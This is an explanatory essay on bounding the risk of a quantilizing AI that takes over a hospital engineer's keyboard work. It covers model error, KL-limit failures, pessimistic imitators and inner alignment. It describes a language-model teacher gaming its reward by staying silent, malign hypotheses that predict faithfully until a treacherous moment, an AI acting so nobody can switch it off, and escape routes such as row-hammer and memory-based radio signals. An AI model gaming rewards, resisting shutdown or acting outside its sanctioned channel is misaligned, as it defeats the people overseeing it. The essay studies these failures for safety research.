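Before taking control, the AI relies on the engineer's estimate of her own risk and on its own model of what she would do. If she underestimates her risk, the AI is still at most 1/φ times as dangerous as she is, but this limit is higher than her estimate implied. If its model of her is wrong, the AI may also do things she would never do.

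### When the engineer misjudges her own risk

Suppose the engineer reports a 0.1% chance that she will enter a trap in the next hour, but the true figure is 2%. With φ at 20%, the AI calculates that its own risk is at most 0.1%/0.2 = 0.5%, when the real limit is 2%/0.2 = 10%. The AI is still at most five times as likely as she is to enter a trap, because the ratio bound doesn't depend on what she reports.

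The proof that the AI should take control does depend on calibration. In the earlier example, the AI expected the human's forecast to rise by 3 points, subtracted 0.5 points for traps, and took control. It should have subtracted 10 points, so the chance of success might fall by 7 points.

Underestimating the risk also leads the hospital to choose too small a φ. In the bell-curve example, where losing the backup subtracts 100 points, the best φ for a risk of 0.1% was 4.8%, which guaranteed a net gain of at least 8.3 points an hour. If the true risk is 2%, the same φ allows up to a 42% chance of losing the backup in an hour, and the worst case is a net loss of about 31 points. The best φ for that risk is about 50%.

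Even a report that is right on average may not be good enough. Suppose the engineer reports 0.1% every hour and this is her true average, but all of the risk falls in the one hour in twenty when she is exhausted, so her risk in those hours is 2%. If the AI took control in every hour, its average risk would be at most 0.5%. But it takes control when it expects to improve most on her own work, which may well be when she is exhausted and its risk could be as high as 10%.

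The hospital would find it hard to notice the mistake in time, because with a true risk of 2% an hour, the engineer still has a 45% chance of getting through a forty-hour week without a disaster.

A cautious hospital could enter 2% in the calculation whatever she reports. With φ at 20%, the AI would then take control only if the expected rise were more than 10 points, so it would delegate far more often. If she is as safe as she thinks, the hospital loses some of the AI's help but takes no extra risk.

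### When the AI's model of her is wrong

A real AI has to quantilize over its human model, since it has no direct access to the engineer's true policy. Let M be the probabilities in the model, and suppose that for every event they are within δ of the true ones. The ratio bound then applies to the model:

trap risk ≤ M(trap)/φ ≤ (ε + δ)/φ

When φ is 5%, an error of one percentage point can add as much as 20 percentage points to the AI's trap risk. The next table combines this error with the engineer's misjudgement of her own risk.

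| φ | Model error δ | Highest trap risk if hers is 0.1% | Highest trap risk if hers is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 0.5% | 10% |
| 20% | 1 point | 5.5% | 15% |
| 5% | None | 2% | 40% |
| 5% | 1 point | 22% | 60% |

If the engineer is very safe, nearly all of the limit on the AI's risk comes from the model's error. The AI's risk is also no longer capped at a fixed multiple of hers. If she would never give some command and the model assigns it a probability of 1%, an AI with φ at 5% might give it 20% of the time.

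The inequality for taking control changes too. Errors in the model can make the AI underestimate how well she would do alone, as well as how likely its own choices are to be traps. If the AI still predicts her forecasts correctly once it knows what has happened,

true gain ≥ expected rise in her forecast − δ − (ε + δ)/φ

With φ at 20%, a trap risk of 0.1% and a model error δ of one point, the AI needs an expected rise of more than 6.5 points. It would have to wait until δ was below about 0.4 points before making the manoeuvre that raised her forecast by 3 points.

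Developers usually train a predictive model to make the KL divergence from the human's true policy to the model small. *Pinsker's inequality*, a standard result in information theory, converts that divergence into a limit on δ:

δ ≤ √(KL/2)

To guarantee an error of at most 1%, the divergence must be at most 0.0002 nats. For an error of at most 0.1%, it must be a hundred times smaller.

Pinsker's inequality covers every event, including those with a probability near 50%, so it is stricter than necessary for rare ones. If the engineer's true risk is 0.1%, a divergence below about 0.0077 nats ensures that the model puts the risk at no more than 1.1%. This is still very demanding, because the divergence is for a whole hour's work and the errors on successive keystrokes add up. If she types 600 characters in the hour, the average divergence per keystroke has to be below about 0.000013 nats, or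 below about 0.0000003 nats to meet Pinsker's condition.

Developers can't easily check this. They can measure how well the model predicts her typing, but the result mixes the model's errors with her own unpredictability. The measurement also covers only the situations where they collected data, and the AI may take the migration into different ones.

### Why good predictors go wrong in new situations

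*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al.) studies an AI that a KL limit keeps close to a predictive model of a trusted person. The paper begins by showing that the AI can be close to the model, and the model close to the person, without the AI being close to the person. Suppose the engineer never gives a certain command and the model puts its probability at 0.5%. The KL divergence from her policy to the model is only about 0.005 nats. An AI that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from her, because it sometimes gives a command she never gives.

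This matters most in new situations. A careful predictor that has never seen the engineer in such a situation can't rule out much, so it has to give some probability to actions she would never take, and an AI seeking a high score can look for those actions. Simple behaviour is especially hard to rule out, because a predictor that prefers simple explanations gives simple patterns more probability. Cohen and colleagues argue that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple in this sense, since a short program can describe "search for whatever earns the most" even if the resulting actions are intricate.

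Their theorem concerns *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized predictor that considers every program that could be generating what it sees. It halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. No computer could run this predictor, but the proof is fairly short:

1. Take any program that predicts the engineer. Choose an event that has never happened, such as the migration's counter passing ten million records.
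2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until the event happens. After that, it predicts that she will maximize some goal.
3. The second program is longer by a fixed number of bits, Δ, so its initial weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
4. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
5. The same is true for every program that predicts her. When the event happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the predictor's total weight is therefore on the maximizing policy.

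An AI can then follow the maximizing policy for the rest of its life while its total KL divergence from the predictor stays at or below Δ bits. Δ is the number of bits needed to specify the goal, the event and how close to the maximum the AI should get, plus a small constant for the code that combines them. If Δ were 20 bits, the predictor would assign the maximizing policy a probability of at least about one in a million, and the total divergence would be at most 20 bits (13.9 nats), however long the AI acted.

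The AI can imitate the engineer exactly until something new happens, then use its whole KL allowance at once. If the only way to earn nearly the maximum reward is to stop people from interfering, a KL limit that permits this policy also permits a catastrophe, even if nobody in the training data would behave that way.

More data helps only by making new events harder to describe, and it does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing that happened in your second month of life. Makers of self-driving cars face this problem in practice, because new road conditions keep turning up even after they have collected enormous amounts of driving data.

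The theorem shows that such policies exist within the limit. With a real predictor they may not exist, depending on how closely it resembles Solomonoff induction. Even if one exists, a real AI would have to search well enough to find it.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model. An AI wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B's base model, which had been trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and also served as the AI's baseline. Another model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the AI received the rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

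The researchers first tried the usual constant penalty on divergence. The AI either found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty or never learned anything. They then gave it a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation and designed it so that it couldn't exceed that budget. They trained three AIs with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

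The AIs with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student was usually silent too, and the rating model gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The AIs used much of their budget in the first few turns. After that, staying silent used almost none of it, because Mixtral assigned a high probability to a quiet conversation staying quiet. The AIs also learned to drop the blank lines between turns so that more rewards would fit into the conversation. An AI with 10 nats couldn't force complete silence, but it used nearly all of its budget trying, with moderate success.

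GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations. It usually preferred the one in which the researchers had allowed less optimization.

| Comparison | Less-optimized teacher judged better | Less-optimized teacher judged more complex and unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

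Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget for total divergence from the base model. Silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. The average divergence per token had halved, so a developer who watched only that figure would have expected the AI to stay closer to the base model. The researchers therefore recommend watching the total divergence.

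A budget of 10 nats allows an AI to always do something that the base model would do once in about 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps saying nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the AI was further from the human writers than its budget suggested. But this is a guess, because they did not check the training data.

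The experiment is good evidence that an AI can use a KL budget to switch a predictive model into a simple pattern and keep it there. It doesn't confirm the claim that high-reward policies are simple because they earn high rewards, since silence is simple regardless of its reward. Mixtral is also not a Bayesian predictor, and a silent teacher is annoying rather than catastrophic. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge all of this and consider today's systems too weak to show the full failure.

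### What carries over to quantilization

The experiment concerns only KL limits. If the base model gives a pattern of conversation a 1 in 22,000 chance, a quantilizer that chooses whole conversations with φ at 1% would produce it at most 0.45% of the time.

The example of the command the engineer never gives does apply here. An AI that copies the model has a ratio of 1 to the model and an infinite ratio to her. The bound (ε + δ)/φ still holds, but it is useful only if δ is small.

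The theorem also applies to quantilizers when φ is very small. It is stated in terms of KL, but its proof shows that no sequence of actions is more than 2^Δ times as likely under the maximizing policy as under the predictor. If Δ is 20 bits, a quantilizer with φ at one in a million can follow that policy all the time. With φ at 10%, the quantilizer could raise a weight of one in a million to at most one in 100,000. However, the proof gives only a minimum for the weight on such policies. Their total weight could be much larger, and all of it counts toward δ.

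A quantilizer that works in short steps is more exposed to miscalibration. With φ at 20%, nine steps allow a sequence to become about two million times as likely, which is more than enough to let a policy with a weight of one in a million determine what the AI does. The baseline can also shift. In the silent teacher example, Mixtral treated the AI's earlier silences as part of the conversation to be continued, so the baseline moved toward whatever the AI had been doing. Similarly, if a human model treats the AI's commands as though the engineer had typed them, each manoeuvre can make the next deviation look more normal.

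Cohen and colleagues also considered limiting the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. They prove that this is much worse than limiting KL. Under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are the highest-scoring ones, even if the AI has a perfect copy of the trusted policy. The error δ is also a total variation distance, but between the engineer and the model rather than between the AI and its baseline.

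### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

A KL limit around an ordinary predictor in effect forbids the AI from doing anything it knows the engineer would never do. Cohen and colleagues propose to forbid anything she *might* never do. Their baseline is a pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021).

The imitator keeps a list of models of the engineer and updates their probabilities only on actions she has chosen herself. A model is plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of all the models that are at least as likely, itself included. At each step, the imitator assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the engineer to act.

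Here is a case with three equally likely models:

| Command | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy radiology files | 50% | 40% | 45% | 40% |
| Copy scanned letters | 30% | 35% | 40% | 30% |
| Check yesterday's batch | 20% | 24% | 15% | 15% |
| Run a new clean-up tool | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask the engineer | | | | 15% |

An ordinary Bayesian predictor would average the models and give the clean-up tool a probability of 0.33%. A quantilizer with φ at 5% might then run it 6.7% of the time. With the pessimistic imitator as the baseline, the AI never runs it.

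As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the engineer does. Any KL limit around the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit around the engineer. Similarly, a quantilizing AI that is at most 1/φ times as likely as the imitator to take an action is also at most 1/φ times as likely as the engineer to take it, so δ disappears from the bound on the AI's own actions. If the imitator's probabilities add up to less than φ, the AI can't fill its top fraction and has to delegate some of the time.

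The chance that the true model ever drops out of the plausible set through bad luck is at most α divided by the model's initial probability. The designers therefore have to set α well below that initial probability, which they can only guess.

Nobody has yet tested the combined method, because nobody knows how to approximate the imitator efficiently enough for practical use. Cohen and colleagues think a collection of separately trained models might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend one where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that it covers every important possibility. They also expect some loss of performance, and write that the method has "no roadmap to A+ performance".

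Too much pessimism leaves the AI unable to act, since almost any action could end badly. *safety cases for pessimism*, a later post on the same idea, suggests being pessimistic only about particular questions, such as whether the AI is telling a lie. The hospital's AI could be pessimistic about whether a command would destroy records, but use its best estimate of how fast each command copies them. The post also argues that an AI that is too pessimistic fails harmlessly, but this is true only if someone else can finish the job.

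### How far the imitator can be trusted

Even without any optimization, the imitator is useful for copying the engineer safely. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda study it in a world that never resets, where one mistake while learning can change everything that follows. They assume that the true model is on the list and that each action has the same effect whoever takes it, like a command typed at a shared keyboard.

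The main result is that an event that would be unlikely if the demonstrator acted the whole time remains unlikely when the imitator acts instead. Its probability can still rise somewhat, because the imitator sometimes asks the demonstrator what to do. Suppose the engineer would take some action 1% of the time, and every plausible model predicts this. The imitator then takes it 1% of the time without asking. If the models' predictions differ for other actions, and this makes the imitator ask her 15% of the time, she takes the action in 1% of those cases, which adds 0.15 percentage points. The total is 1.15 times her usual probability, and such factors can multiply over many steps. The proof therefore relies on the imitator asking less and less often.

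They show that it does:

expected sum over all steps of (chance of asking)³ ≤ A × (24/w + 12)/α³

A is the number of actions and w is the true model's initial probability. The sum is finite, so the chance of asking falls toward zero.

These bounds are extremely loose. If a demonstrator has two possible actions, the true model has an initial probability of 50%, and we accept a 1% chance of ever losing the true model, the formula allows nearly a billion steps on which the imitator is certain to ask. Over 1,000 steps, the bound on unlikely events is below 100% only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about 10^(−42,800). Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they don't know whether better rates are possible and call this a ripe area for research.

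The imitator did far better in a simulation. A travel agent chose restaurants for three fussy clients by deciding on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent's tastes. A client would quit if the recommendations became clearly inconsistent with the client's demands. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the agent about 487 times per run on average, roughly 4% of the times a client needed a recommendation, and no client ever quit. The task was much simpler than a hospital migration, because the imitator's starting models included the true one and the clients' demands never changed.

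### Can a capable predictor be trusted?

So far, the model's errors have come from a lack of data. Byrnes raises a different worry in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*. He accepts that the timeline protocol is safe if the AI accurately predicts what the engineer will do and what she will report, but he doubts that developers can build a capable enough predictor without giving it aims of its own.

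Byrnes gives the example of a person writing a blog post on AI safety who is about to type a new idea. To predict how the idea will turn out better than the writer can, the AI must already have thought of it and worked through its consequences. Byrnes thinks the AI would have to try different lines of thought, learn which ones are useful and set itself subgoals, such as studying a branch of mathematics because it might help with lens design. Adjusting the probabilities on a list of hypotheses would not be enough. Such a system might work out that it could learn more if nobody could switch it off, and act to bring that about.

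This is an example of the *inner alignment* problem, in which training rewards a system for one thing but the system ends up pursuing another. Byrnes describes two ways it could happen. A planner might arise inside a neural network during training, with a goal that has only correlated with accurate prediction so far. Or developers might build a planner on purpose and fail to connect its goal to the right concept in its learned model of the world. In either case, he expects that this problem will have to be solved before anyone can prove that the system predicts well.

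Kosoy agrees that a capable AI needs to learn to think this way and is trying to formalize it, but doesn't accept that this need invalidates the approach. Kosoy's theory sets a standard for an AI to meet and doesn't assume any particular algorithm. Kosoy thinks any learning algorithm worth using must come close to the best possible performance, averaged over some natural set of starting beliefs. Nobody can yet say what those beliefs are for deep learning.

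Byrnes had also suggested that inner misalignment can't arise in a system that only updates probabilities on a list of hypotheses. Kosoy replies that it can, in the form of *malign hypotheses*, which contain a model of an agent that predicts correctly until a wrong prediction would serve the agent's goals. As in Kosoy's comparison with cryptography, a proof could protect against every such attack at once, but only under assumptions about how much weight these hypotheses have.

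Mispredicting the engineer's forecast does less harm to a quantilizer than mispredicting her behaviour. Her forecast affects only the ranking, so the trap risk is still at most ε/φ, although the AI might take control when it should have delegated. Mispredicting her behaviour changes the baseline. Suppose a malign hypothesis with a weight of 1% predicts her perfectly for months and then, in one critical hour, predicts that she will wipe the servers. With φ at 5%, the AI might wipe them with a probability of 20%. Nobody could have caught this by testing the earlier predictions, because they were all correct.

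The pessimistic imitator offers a defence because it asks the engineer whenever plausible models disagree. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents it this way, and a commenter on the post asked how many questions this would take. Suppose there are *N* models, one of them true, and *N* dangerous decisions. On every decision at least one false model disagrees with the true one, and on one unknown decision all the false models agree on the same catastrophic action. The AI then has to ask every time. The number of questions grows in proportion to one over the true model's initial probability, which could be extremely small for a model of a human.

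One of the authors replied that most false models would make obvious mistakes early on. At least half of the false models with more weight than the true one would probably fail to predict the next paragraph somebody wrote. The first questions would therefore quickly eliminate all the false models except the treacherous ones.

Another commenter sketched a method for that case. It assumes that there are only two actions, that every model makes definite predictions, and that the malign models have a combined weight of at most *m*. The AI acts without asking if the models that favour one action outweigh the others by more than *m*, since the malign models alone could not have tipped the balance. If the true model has a weight of at least *w*, the number of questions is roughly

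log(1/m) + m/w

At first, each question removes about half of the remaining weight. Later, each one removes at least one model with a weight of *w* or more. If *m* is 1% and *w* is 0.01%, the AI needs a little over a hundred questions. A reply accepted the sketch for this simple case but expected the second term to become (m/w)² for people who behave randomly, or 10,000 in this example.

It is an open question whether m/w has any reasonable limit. One participant in the discussion thought there was a significant probability that it is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. The true model may need a long description of which part of the world to predict. A hypothesis about an agent looking for influential predictions to corrupt may need a much shorter one, because the agent would pick out the important decisions itself. The commenter who proposed the method suggested choosing starting beliefs that remove this advantage.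 The other participant feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining gap.

The discussion also raised two practical problems. Efficient learning methods probably run one model most of the time, so running enough models to detect treachery could take a lot of compute. Asking for help can also be unsafe, because if many AIs have the same doubts, they might all stop and wait at once.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) are more optimistic in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They dispute six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, including one about systems that behave well in training in order to deceive their developers. However, their conclusion is about imitation. A quantilizer can multiply the probability of an imitator's mistakes by 1/φ, so an error rate that is harmless in an imitator may be dangerous in a quantilizer.

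### Effects outside the keyboard

All of these guarantees assume, as the timeline protocol does, that the AI affects the world only through the keyboard. Faults in the operating system can break this assumption, and Byrnes also mentions a program that uses the computer's memory to transmit radio signals. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* adds row-hammer attacks, in which a program repeatedly accesses memory to change nearby data it has no permission to touch. Kosoy calls malign hypotheses that cause such effects *non-Cartesian daemons*, to distinguish them from Cartesian daemons, which do their damage through the intended outputs.

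A larger φ doesn't help here, because the engineer's policy assigns probabilities to commands, not to what happens inside the AI's hardware. Even an AI that always delegates has to run calculations to predict what she will do, and the damage could occur while it runs them.

Byrnes considers the intended output channel the harder part of the problem. But unless homomorphic encryption becomes much more efficient, the hospital would have to rely on ordinary computer security to limit the program's effects to the keyboard.
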